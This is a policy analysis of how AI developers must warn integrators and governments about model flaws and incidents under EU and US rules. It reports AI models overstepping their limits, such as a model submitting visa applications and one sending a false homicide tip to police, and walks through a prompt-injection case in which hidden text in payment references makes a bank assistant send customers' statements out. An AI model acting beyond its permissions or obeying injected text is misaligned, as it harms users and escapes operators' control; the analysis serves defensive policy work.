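The balance is different for flaws like EchoLeak because the potential victims can protect themselves before anyone repairs the model. The maker of an e-mail assistant could stop it from sending messages without the user's approval, or keep it out of the folder with the invoices. To do that, the maker needs to know what an attacker could achieve and which permissions make it possible, but does not need a working copy of the attack.

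## Warning the companies that build on a model

A developer usually learns of a flaw in its model before integrators do, because it hears from many customers and can inspect its own systems. No frontier AI law appears to give integrators a general right to a warning (downstream notice). They have a right to documentation and to be told about some leaks of personal data, plus any rights their contracts add.

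### Documentation under the AI Act

Under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers may protect their trade secrets. Developers of free open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

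This duty has applied since August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the licence, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. An integrator needs much of this to build a product. The list does not include known flaws, security incidents, planned changes or a retirement date.

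An integrator could argue that a serious known flaw is one of the model's limitations. Suppose a developer's documentation recommends version 3 of its model for reading e-mail, and the developer then discovers that version 3 follows instructions hidden in messages. The documentation no longer gives a good understanding of the model, so the developer should arguably correct it. But the developer only has to make the documentation available, so it could probably meet this duty by correcting a web page, even if no integrator looks at the page for a month.

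The European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to updating the documentation when the relevant facts change, including when they release a new version of the same model. Signatories also publish a contact address where integrators can request more information. They must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request except in exceptional circumstances.

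Fourteen days might be acceptable to an engineer who is choosing a model, but not to a company that has to report an attack within 24 hours. The integrator must also know enough to ask. The Code ties these requests to the integrator's duties under the AI Act, so a developer might refuse to help with a report under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *Recital 101* does say that integrators need documentation to meet their obligations under "this or other regulations", but recitals only help to interpret a law and do not create duties of their own.

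### Leaks of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to a duty to warn. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When an integrator sends its customers' e-mails to a developer's API, the integrator is usually the controller and the developer its processor. Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach.

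The GDPR sets no fixed number of hours for a processor to tell the controller about a breach, but it also sets no minimum severity. The processor must report even a small breach to the controller, who then decides whether it is serious enough to report to the authorities.

This duty applies only when a security failure has caused personal data to be lost, altered or exposed. It does not cover a model that writes insecure code, or a dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited yet. It also may not cover a developer that sells through a cloud host. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, the developer does not receive customers' prompts, so it is probably not a processor of that data and would not have to notify the integrator under this rule, even if it knew exactly how attackers were getting the data out. Amazon would have to notify the integrator, but might not know about the flaw.

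### Reports that go only to governments

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to tell integrators and users how to report serious incidents to the developer or the authorities. The developer must investigate, then send the AI Office a report covering the chain of events, its corrective measures and a root cause analysis. An integrator whose product was involved would want much the same information, but the Code does not require the developer to send it the report.

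The laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents to state authorities, but none appears to require them to notify integrators. A developer could promise to notify integrators in its published safety framework, but integrators could not enforce that promise under these laws.

### What contracts add

OpenAI's services agreement is an example of the standard terms a small integrator might accept. A June 2025 copy allows OpenAI to update its services but requires it to e-mail the customer if an update "materially reduces" their functionality. The customer then has five business days to use its right to end the agreement on 30 days' written notice, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. A revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas still described the same right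 to leave in May.

Five business days is too short for a company that has built a product around the model to test an alternative properly before deciding whether to leave. The clause also gives OpenAI a reason to interpret "materially" narrowly, because every notice lets the customer leave the contract. A change like the extra formatting around GPT-4's code in 2023 might not count as a reduction. The clause covers updates, so it wouldn't help an integrator if attackers were exploiting its product through a flaw that was there from the start.

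OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* requires OpenAI to notify customers when it adds another company that will handle their data, and gives them 30 days to object. OpenAI can give this notice in a blog post, and e-mails only customers who have subscribed. An integrator that hasn't subscribed could therefore miss the whole objection period.

Developers tend to give the most notice when they retire a model, as with the six months OpenAI allowed for GPT-5. Retirement is planned, affects everyone who uses the model and does not embarrass the developer. Standard terms do less to ensure a warning about an exploited flaw, which is unplanned, affects only some users and embarrasses the developer.

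Larger customers can negotiate contract terms on when and how the developer must warn them. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to require suppliers to report vulnerabilities early enough for the manufacturers to meet their own deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act. A clause might require the developer to phone a named contact within 12 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in a model version the integrator uses.

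The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets security rules for financial firms, gives banks more leverage. If a supplier's service supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to make the supplier tell the bank about developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the service as agreed. An assistant that answers questions about account fees might not count as critical, in which case the bank would still have to negotiate for such a term.

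### When the integrator's deadlines begin

Suppose a bank's phone app has an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The bank calls the developer's API directly. Attackers send customers one-cent payments with instructions hidden in the payment reference. When a customer asks about recent transactions, the assistant reads the reference, follows the instructions and sends the customer's statements to an outside address.

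On Monday at 09:00, the developer learns that this is happening. If it phones the bank at once to say that statements have leaked, the bank can check its logs. If the bank then confirms the attack at 13:00 and classifies it as a major incident at 15:00, it has three sets of deadlines to meet, assuming its app is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Rule | What starts the deadline | Due if the developer warns at once | Due if the developer waits 15 days |
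|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The bank learns that personal data has leaked | Monday's leak reported by Thursday 09:00 | Friday 09:00 of the third week |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The bank is reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting its app | First warning by Tuesday 13:00, fuller report by Thursday 13:00 | Wednesday 13:00 and Friday 13:00 of the third week |
| DORA | The bank classifies the incident as major | First report by Monday 19:00 | Tuesday 19:00 of the third week |

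The GDPR deadline starts with the phone call because, under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a controller is aware of a breach once its processor has told it. Under DORA, the bank must report the incident within four hours of classifying it and, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. DORA's deadline expires first, even though it starts last. The bank therefore needs to understand the attack well enough to classify it on the first day, which is difficult without the developer's help.

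#### If the developer says nothing

The last column assumes that the developer waits 15 days, phones the bank at 09:00 on the Tuesday of the third week, and the bank then works at the same speed. The delay does not make the bank late, because none of its deadlines has started, but the attack continues. If the attackers get statements from 40 customers a day, the delay exposes another 600 customers. The bank could have prevented much of this by stopping the assistant from reading payment references.

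The developer would probably have broken the GDPR if it had known that customers' statements were leaking. Its position would be better if it had known only that the hidden instruction worked, not whose data had leaked. It might have reported to the government on time, since the EU Code allows two to 15 days for the first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

The bank might also learn of the attack from someone other than its supplier, for example a customer who complains on the fourth day that a stranger has quoted her balance to her. According to Addleshaw Goddard, knowledge from a customer complaint or a media report can start the Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines just as a supplier's warning can. The bank would then have to investigate promptly, without being able to inspect the model's internals and without knowing that other banks had the same problem. It might wrongly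 conclude that someone had stolen the customer's phone. If the authorities later asked why the bank had needed another 11 days, it would have to show from its records that it had seriously tried to find out what happened.

Longer supply chains make this worse. If a software company sells the assistant to several banks, the developer may have no contact with the banks. The software company would have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, and each bank would have to report under the GDPR and DORA. A warning that spends two days at each company could reach the banks' security teams on Friday.

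### OpenAI and the Mixpanel breach

In November 2025 OpenAI was itself a customer that depended on a supplier's warning. It used Mixpanel, a data analytics company, to measure use of the website where API customers manage their accounts. On 9 November Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had broken into part of its systems and copied a data set, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

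SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Mixpanel told OpenAI about the breach shortly after discovering it. But OpenAI did not receive the stolen data set until 25 November, 16 days after the discovery. The next day, OpenAI published an account of the breach and began e-mailing the affected organisations, their administrators and individual users.

The data included names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. It did not include prompts, answers, passwords or API keys, so the integrators' own customers were not directly affected. OpenAI warned recipients that criminals could use the details to write convincing fake e-mails, and said that it never asks for passwords or keys by e-mail. It told them they did not need to replace their keys. OpenAI also stopped using Mixpanel.

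OpenAI acted quickly once it had the data set, and could hardly have named the affected customers before then. It already knew that Mixpanel was investigating, so it could have sent a general warning about fake e-mails earlier. But that would have alarmed many customers whose details were not in the data set, and most companies already warn their staff about fake e-mails.

CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI had notified all API users of the breach, but OpenAI described notices only to those affected. OpenAI's public account at first mentioned only API users. On 19 December OpenAI corrected it to add that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, and said it had notified them at the same time as the others.

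Notifying people was relatively easy in this case because OpenAI had a list of those affected, the data included their addresses, and the steps they should take did not depend on what they had built.

### The faults in Claude

Three separate faults in the software that runs Claude made some of its answers worse in August and September 2025, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains.

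One fault, the routing error, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August, affecting 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, and a routine change on 29 August made it much more common. A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made the model insert words that did not belong, such as a Thai greeting in an English answer, or make obvious mistakes in code. The third arose when Anthropic rewrote the step that picks the next word, which exposed an old bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular chip). The bug could exclude the most likely word from the model's choices.

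| Date in 2025 | What happened | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing error begins | |
| 25–26 August | The two other faults begin | |
| 29 August | The routing error becomes more common | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 gave worse answers between 25 and 28 August |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a fix for the routing error | |
| 9 September | | Two faults affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5; both are resolved |
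| 12 September | Anthropic undoes the word-picking change for Opus 3 | One of the faults also affected Opus 3 |
| 17 September | | Full technical account |

IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) dates the August notice, and the September notices are in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's public status page. The first notice about the routing error appears to be the one from 9 September, five weeks after the error began and five days after Anthropic started fixing it. It came too late for integrators to switch to another model during those weeks. They could still use the dates to recheck old work, such as code Sonnet 4 wrote in the week when the routing error was at its worst.

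The September notice also listed only Anthropic's own website, developer console, API and programming tool as affected. According to the later account, the routing error had also affected up to 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's service. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September, nine days after the status page had described the problem as resolved.

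These shares are small, but at Bedrock's peak rate about 1,800 of every million requests from an integrator would have been misrouted. The errors were also spread unevenly, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. An integrator on Bedrock that investigated such complaints and then checked the status page could reasonably have concluded that its own product was at fault.

Anthropic could not have warned anyone on 5 August, because it didn't yet know about the problem. Its tests had missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. But users had complained since early August, and by late August Anthropic had opened an investigation. It could have announced then that it was looking into the complaints, as it does for outages. When Opus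 4.8's service degraded one morning in June, Anthropic first posted on its status page only that it was investigating (*Opus 4.8 degraded service*, 2026). It posted a message about the cause 16 minutes later, and the incident was over within 47 minutes.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the August notice notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, he adds that Anthropic had previously stressed that it does not change a released model's weights without changing its version number. An integrator that insists on a fixed version is protected against new weights, but not against faults like those in the August notice.

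Even the repair could affect integrators. Anthropic noted that its corrected method might select slightly different words, and that some customers might benefit from adjusting a setting that controls how many candidate words the model considers. An integrator that tuned its product while the fault was present would need to know the dates of both the fault and the fix.

### What a useful notice contains

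Longpre and colleagues found that most forms for reporting flaws to developers have no standard fields for the version and access route. Integrators need the same details from the developer. For the attack on the bank's assistant, a useful notice might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Version 3, including versions that customers have fine-tuned; version 4 is not affected |
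| Access routes | The developer's API and all cloud hosts |
| Dates | Attacks seen since Saturday |
| Severity | Text from strangers can make the model send private data to an outside address, if the product lets it contact outside addresses |
| Interim measures | Remove payment references from prompts, or require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything |
| Expected fix | A filter on Tuesday and a retrained version in about three weeks |
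| Next update | Tuesday at 09:00, even if there is nothing new |

Severity is the hardest part of a warning for the developer to judge, because it depends on the product. The same flaw does little harm in a program that summarises public news but serious harm in one that can make payments. A single score like those in CVE entries would be too high for some integrators and too low for others. The developer helps more by stating what an attacker can do and which permissions the attack requires, so that each integrator can work out its own risk.

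Developers already write notices like this for their installed apps. In 2026 an attack on TanStack, a set of free software components, exposed the keys OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* named the affected systems, told Mac users to update by 12 June to keep their apps working, and said that passwords and API keys were safe. The last point is easy to forget, but without it thousands of customers might replace their keys for no reason.

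### Early warning, leaks and too many alerts

The case for early warning is strongest when the integrator can do something the developer can't. In the bank example, the developer may need weeks to retrain the model, while the bank can turn off the affected feature in minutes. If the developer can repair its own service within an hour, a warning before the repair adds little. The developer should still tell the bank afterwards, because the bank has to find out whose statements leaked and report the leak.

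Early information is often wrong. A developer may mistake a model's invented output for a real leak, or name the wrong version. An integrator that shuts down a product because of a false alarm loses money and may take the next warning less seriously. The reporting rules for ordinary software address this by requiring little information at first. According to Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers giving a first warning under the Cyber Resilience Act need only say that they are dealing with a reportable event and where the product is available. A developer could similarly send a short alert marked as unconfirmed and follow it with details or a retraction.

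Leaks are a more serious objection. A confidential message to a large developer's thousands of business customers would soon leak. Some recipients may be attackers, since almost anyone can open an API account. If the message contained the hidden instruction from the bank example, attackers could try it on every other assistant that uses the model.

A developer can reduce this risk by leaving the instruction out of its warning. It can also warn customers in stages, first those whose products are under attack, then those whose products have similar permissions. To do that, it must know what its customers have built. On its own API, the developer can see which customers let the model use outside tools. For customers of a cloud host, it may need the host to identify them and pass on the warning, and the host could leak the warning or forget to send it.

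Under staged notice, large customers with a named contact at the developer would probably hear about a flaw first, and a small company with the same flaw might hear days later. That delay is defensible if the developer sets the order by exposure to the attack, but much harder to justify to the small company's users if it sets the order by contract size.

The remaining worry is that integrators would get too many alerts and stop reading them. A developer may change the software around a model many times a month, and an integrator may depend on dozens of suppliers. Confirmed attacks through a particular model version should be much rarer than routine changes, so developers could put routine changes in a public log and send direct messages only for attacks and other urgent problems. If the notices had a standard machine-readable format, each integrator could also filter out those about versions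 and access routes it does not use.

Declines in quality are harder to sort because they have no obvious point at which they become urgent. Few integrators would have wanted a message about a routing error that affected 0.8% of requests, but many would have wanted one at 16%. A contract could set the threshold, for example by requiring notice when a known fault affects more than 1% of the customer's own requests in a day. The developer would then have to measure the share of affected requests for each customer, since an average across all customers can hide the few who get most of the bad answers.

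## Which incidents must be reported to governments, and how fast

A developer that never warned the bank in the last example might still have to report the attack to a government. That depends more on how each law defines a reportable incident than on its deadline. California would not require a report even if 10,000 of the bank's customers lost $1,000 each, because the $10 million total is far below the state's threshold. The EU might require one if a few dozen customers' statements leaked.

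The table lists the rules for a first report. For comparison, it includes the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers ordinary software. The White House row describes a demand whose legal force is doubtful.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | When the period starts | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Under the Code, when the developer knows its model was involved | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
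| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers above thresholds close to California's | Critical safety incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
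| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Developers above thresholds close to California's | Critical safety incident | When the developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
| White House statement, October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Not stated | "Immediately" | Not stated |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident | When the manufacturer is reasonably certain | 24 hours | National computer emergency team and ENISA |

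### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures. Under Article 3, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to

- a person's death or serious harm to their health,
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure,
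- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death can be enough to require a report, even if the model did not directly cause it. For example, if a pharmacy's AI assistant recommends a fatal dose and a patient takes it, the developer of the underlying model may have to report the death.

The Act gives no number of days, but the voluntary Code of Practice does. Except in unusual circumstances, signatories must send their first report within

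- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out,
- 10 days for a death, and
- 15 days for the other kinds of serious harm.

A developer therefore has twice as long to report a death as a break-in. It may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death, and a break-in may still be going on when the developer discovers it.

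Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which can be long after the event. A newspaper might report the pharmacy death without naming the model. If the pharmacy uses the model through a cloud host, the developer would probably learn of the model's involvement only if the pharmacy or the host told it.

The Act's definition of a serious incident lists only kinds of harm, so it has no equivalent to the five-day category. A signatory to the Code that discovers a theft of its weights has promised to report it even if nobody has used the copy. A developer that has not signed could argue that no serious incident has happened yet. If the AI Office learned of the theft, it could still investigate under the duty of adequate cybersecurity.

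A developer that breaks the reporting duty can face the same fine as for poor security, up to 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company.

### Critical safety incidents in three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires reports from any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning counts towards this total, but the company must have used that much computing power itself, so an integrator that fine-tunes a rented model would not normally have to report.

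The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

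Only the last kind of incident can occur before anyone is hurt. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, so developers do not have to report such deception.

"Catastrophic risk" has the same threshold as in Illinois: either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that gave 60 people fatal medical advice would probably not qualify, although a single such death could be reportable in the EU.

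The definition also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". After an accident involving a product built on a model, the developer could argue that the damage was caused by the integrator's software or by the permissions the integrator gave the model.

#### California's two deadlines

A developer must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

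The shorter deadline applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, which limits how much early warning it gives. If thieves steal the weights and threaten to use them in an attack the next day, the theft does not meet the first definition because it has not yet injured anyone. A sensible developer would call the police anyway, but this law might not require that.

The report can be very short. It covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the section reproduced by CounselStack, an online legal library. The developer can amend the report later. The public can also use the reporting system, so an integrator could report an incident that its supplier had not, though it might struggle to explain why the incident qualified.

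If a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue fails to report, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

#### Seventy-two hours in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, but all three states use similar definitions. From January, a company that operates in all three will therefore usually have to report an incident within 72 hours, so California's deadline will matter much less. The shorter deadline does not make less serious incidents reportable. New York and Illinois both set maximum penalties of $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

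The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report the theft of model weights if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed. Later amendments agreed with the governor brought the definition of a reportable incident close to California's. This made the rules more consistent for developers that operate in several states, but it removed a much earlier trigger that could have given New York time to act.

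### What the White House required in October 2026

On 9 October, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had used government and other systems without permission. For example, one model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department did not process any of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

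#### Legal basis

The task force called notification "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", but it cited no law. The only agreement it mentioned was a memorandum of understanding with frontier developers, presumably the accord that six companies had signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes that accord as a single page of voluntary commitments.

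Later events suggest that the statement did not create a legal duty. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*), which would make little sense if the law already did. On 17 October its chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

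#### Scope and penalties

The demand applies to all AI companies, including those that did not sign the accord. The statement does not define "incident", so read literally it would cover every harmful answer a chatbot gives, which the task force almost certainly did not intend. It also names no office to receive reports, although the task force expects companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public. If it applied that requirement to every company, integrators would gain a right to be warned, which the state laws do not give them.

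The statement warns that delay and inadequate remedies "will not be tolerated" but mentions no other consequence. Curi and colleagues noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce this.

A company that ignored the demand could still get into legal trouble. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The FTC, whose head is another vice chair, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. But a prosecutor or regulator would have to show that the company had broken one of those laws, and failure to follow the statement would probably not be enough.

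Emil Michael, a Defense Department official and vice chair, is responsible for building the reporting system. On 12 November he was still reporting progress on national standards for it, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. When officials met the companies again in December, the dates they agreed were for the accord's internal teams, auditors and oversight committees (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)).

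#### Voluntary federal practices

One week after the statement, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a more careful definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). An "SI control incident" occurs when an AI agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications would fit this definition because the model had been told to use a practice form, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

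The agencies exclude actions that an attacker directs. If hidden text makes an assistant send out a customer's statements, the agencies treat the assistant as having followed an instruction, even though neither its operator nor the customer gave it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. An attack can still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and other reporting rules may apply to it.

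In voluntary practices, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA ask companies to meet their existing legal duties and to share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Federal guidance can become binding in one way through California law. California, like Illinois, can let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule or guidance document instead of the state's own reporting rules. A developer that chooses this option violates California law if it fails to follow the federal rule or document. The October practices are unlikely to qualify because sharing under them is voluntary, but Michael's standards might.

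### Harm and exploitation as triggers

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report when a vulnerability is exploited, even if nobody has shown a loss. The state AI laws mostly require one only after someone has been hurt. The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, though its threshold for harm is much lower, and the Code also covers breaches that have not hurt anyone.

These triggers serve different purposes. The state laws are meant to alert governments to catastrophic risks without overloading developers or officials, and a high threshold keeps the number of reports small. The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to limit an attack while it is happening. A report that arrives after 50 people have been injured may help prevent the next incident, but comes too late to help an integrator switch off a vulnerable feature.

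Exploitation also has a weakness as a trigger, because it requires an attacker. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the pharmacy's fatal advice would not be reportable if the model had simply made a mistake. A reporting law for models therefore needs a trigger based on harm, and could add one based on exploitation.

### Three hypothetical events

The table applies the definitions to a theft of weights, an attack on one integrator's product and a tampered update. In all three cases, the developer has signed the EU Code and nobody has been physically injured.

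| Rule | Stolen weights | Flaw exploited in one product | Tampered update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act on its own | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, within 5 days | Possibly, within 5 or 15 days | Probably, within 5 days |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | No |
| White House statement | Yes, "immediately" | Yes, "immediately" | Yes, "immediately" |
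| Federal definition of a control incident | No | No | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not | Yes, by the integrator if its app is a product | Yes, if the model is part of a product |

#### Stolen weights with no known harm

Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a rented model. The developer discovers the theft a month later but finds no sign that anyone has used the copy. Under the Code, the developer has to tell the AI Office within five days of discovering the theft.

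The state laws do not require a report, because the theft has not resulted in death or injury. The value of the weights does not change this, even if it exceeds $1 billion and California's definition of property includes intangible property, because the developer still has its own copy and a catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something dangerous. If somebody used the stolen copy to hurt a person a year later, the theft would become reportable only then.

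Another European law may require an even faster report. Under a 2024 regulation implementing the NIS 2 Directive, the theft of a cloud provider's trade secrets counts as a significant incident, and the provider must send a first warning to the national authorities within 24 hours. Weights are probably trade secrets. If the developer's API counts as a cloud service, the developer would therefore have to report stolen weights within 24 hours because of its own loss, regardless of the danger to the public.

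The federal definition of a control incident would cover a model copying itself out without being instructed to, but it does not cover theft by humans.

#### A flaw exploited in one integrator's product

In the bank example, attackers obtain customers' statements through payment references. If the bank's app is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, the bank has to report this, even though the flaw is partly in the developer's model.

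Under the AI Act, the duty to report depends partly on whether the leak counts as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so the AI Office could expect a report within 15 days. The developer could reply that thieves took the statements and nobody has shown that it or the bank broke data protection law. The AI Office could also treat the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach, which would shorten the deadline to five days.

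No American state's frontier AI law would require a report. The stolen statements might be embarrassing and costly, but the damage would be far less than $1 billion.

If the same attack affected five banks, the national computer emergency teams might receive five reports about five apps. Data protection and financial authorities would receive other reports. The AI Office, which has the power to question the developer about the model, might receive none. Someone would have to notice that all five apps used the same model, and a report from the developer would make that quicker.

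#### A tampered update

An attacker breaks into the developer's systems and alters a new version of the model so that it writes insecure code for one bank. The developer notices after four days and restores the old version. It finds no evidence that anyone exploited the code.

The Code probably requires a report within five days, but the developer could dispute whether the breach was "serious". If the altered model also runs in the developer's own phone app, the Cyber Resilience Act probably requires a first warning within 24 hours, since malicious code in an update is a standard example of a severe incident. If customers can use the model only through the API, the Act probably does not apply.

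The state laws again require an injury, and they would treat two very similar attacks differently. If an attacker altered the model's weights and someone later died as a result, the attack would count as the first kind of critical safety incident. If the attacker altered only the software that passes prompts to the model, it would not count, even if someone died, because that software is separate from the weights.

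The federal agencies' definition of a control incident specifically excludes deliberately backdoored models. None of the three events meets that definition, but each would interest Michael, whose system is supposed to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The October practices were written for AI agents that exceed their instructions, so they would be a poor basis for the whole federal reporting system.

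### Early reports and accurate reports

The Frontier Model Forum objects to broad reporting triggers and also warns governments against setting deadlines too early. A company that has to report before it understands an incident may give the wrong cause, and its engineers may spend the first hours writing to officials instead of stopping an attack.

Supporters of early reports want governments to hear about a danger while they can still reduce it. The California Legislature, in its findings, describes timely reports as essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting a legal duty, on the ground that frontier AI, like civilian nuclear power and aviation, poses extreme risks to national security. Hoefer cites work by the AI governance think tank GovAI that recommends ways to encourage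 candid, early reports.

The Forum's two warnings need separate answers, because a broad trigger increases the number of reports, while a short deadline makes each report less complete. Governments can deal with incomplete reports by requiring very little at first, as the Cyber Resilience Act does with its 24-hour warning. California requires only four items but allows 15 days, so it could shorten the deadline considerably without creating more work for developers.

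The warning about broad triggers is more convincing. Models often give strange or harmful answers, and a rule as loose as the White House's could produce a flood of reports. But thefts of a frontier model's weights and tampered updates should both be rare, so requiring reports of them would add few cases and could help a government warn other developers before the same attacker reached them. Attacks on integrators' products are probably more common, so a law might require reports only when an attacker is confirmed to have exploited a flaw in the model that could affect several products.

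#### What an early report can cost the developer

A candid report may reveal what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer points out that this information could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to wait until the facts are certain and write as little as possible. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but this does not by itself stop a plaintiff from seeking the same facts in court.

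The Trump administration discussed legal protection for companies that report incidents at its 12 November meeting, but accounts differ on who would receive it. CNA describes options for letting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a recommendation that agencies limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report.

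Such protection could lead companies to report more honestly. If it only kept a report from being used as evidence against the company, victims could still prove their case by other means. But if it shielded the company from all liability for the incident, the bank's customers might have to bear losses that the developer could have prevented.

#### When nobody has noticed yet

All of the legal deadlines start only after the developer knows something about the incident, which can take months. In one case that Anthropic disclosed in October, its model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. According to Hoefer, the police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident.

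Even a 24-hour deadline would have removed only the last part of that delay. A deadline that starts at discovery can also favour a company with poor monitoring, because it discovers incidents later or never. Starting the deadline at the event itself would be unfair to a company that had monitored its models properly and still missed something. A short deadline after discovery, combined with a separate duty to monitor, would be better. The October practices recommend monitoring, but they are voluntary.

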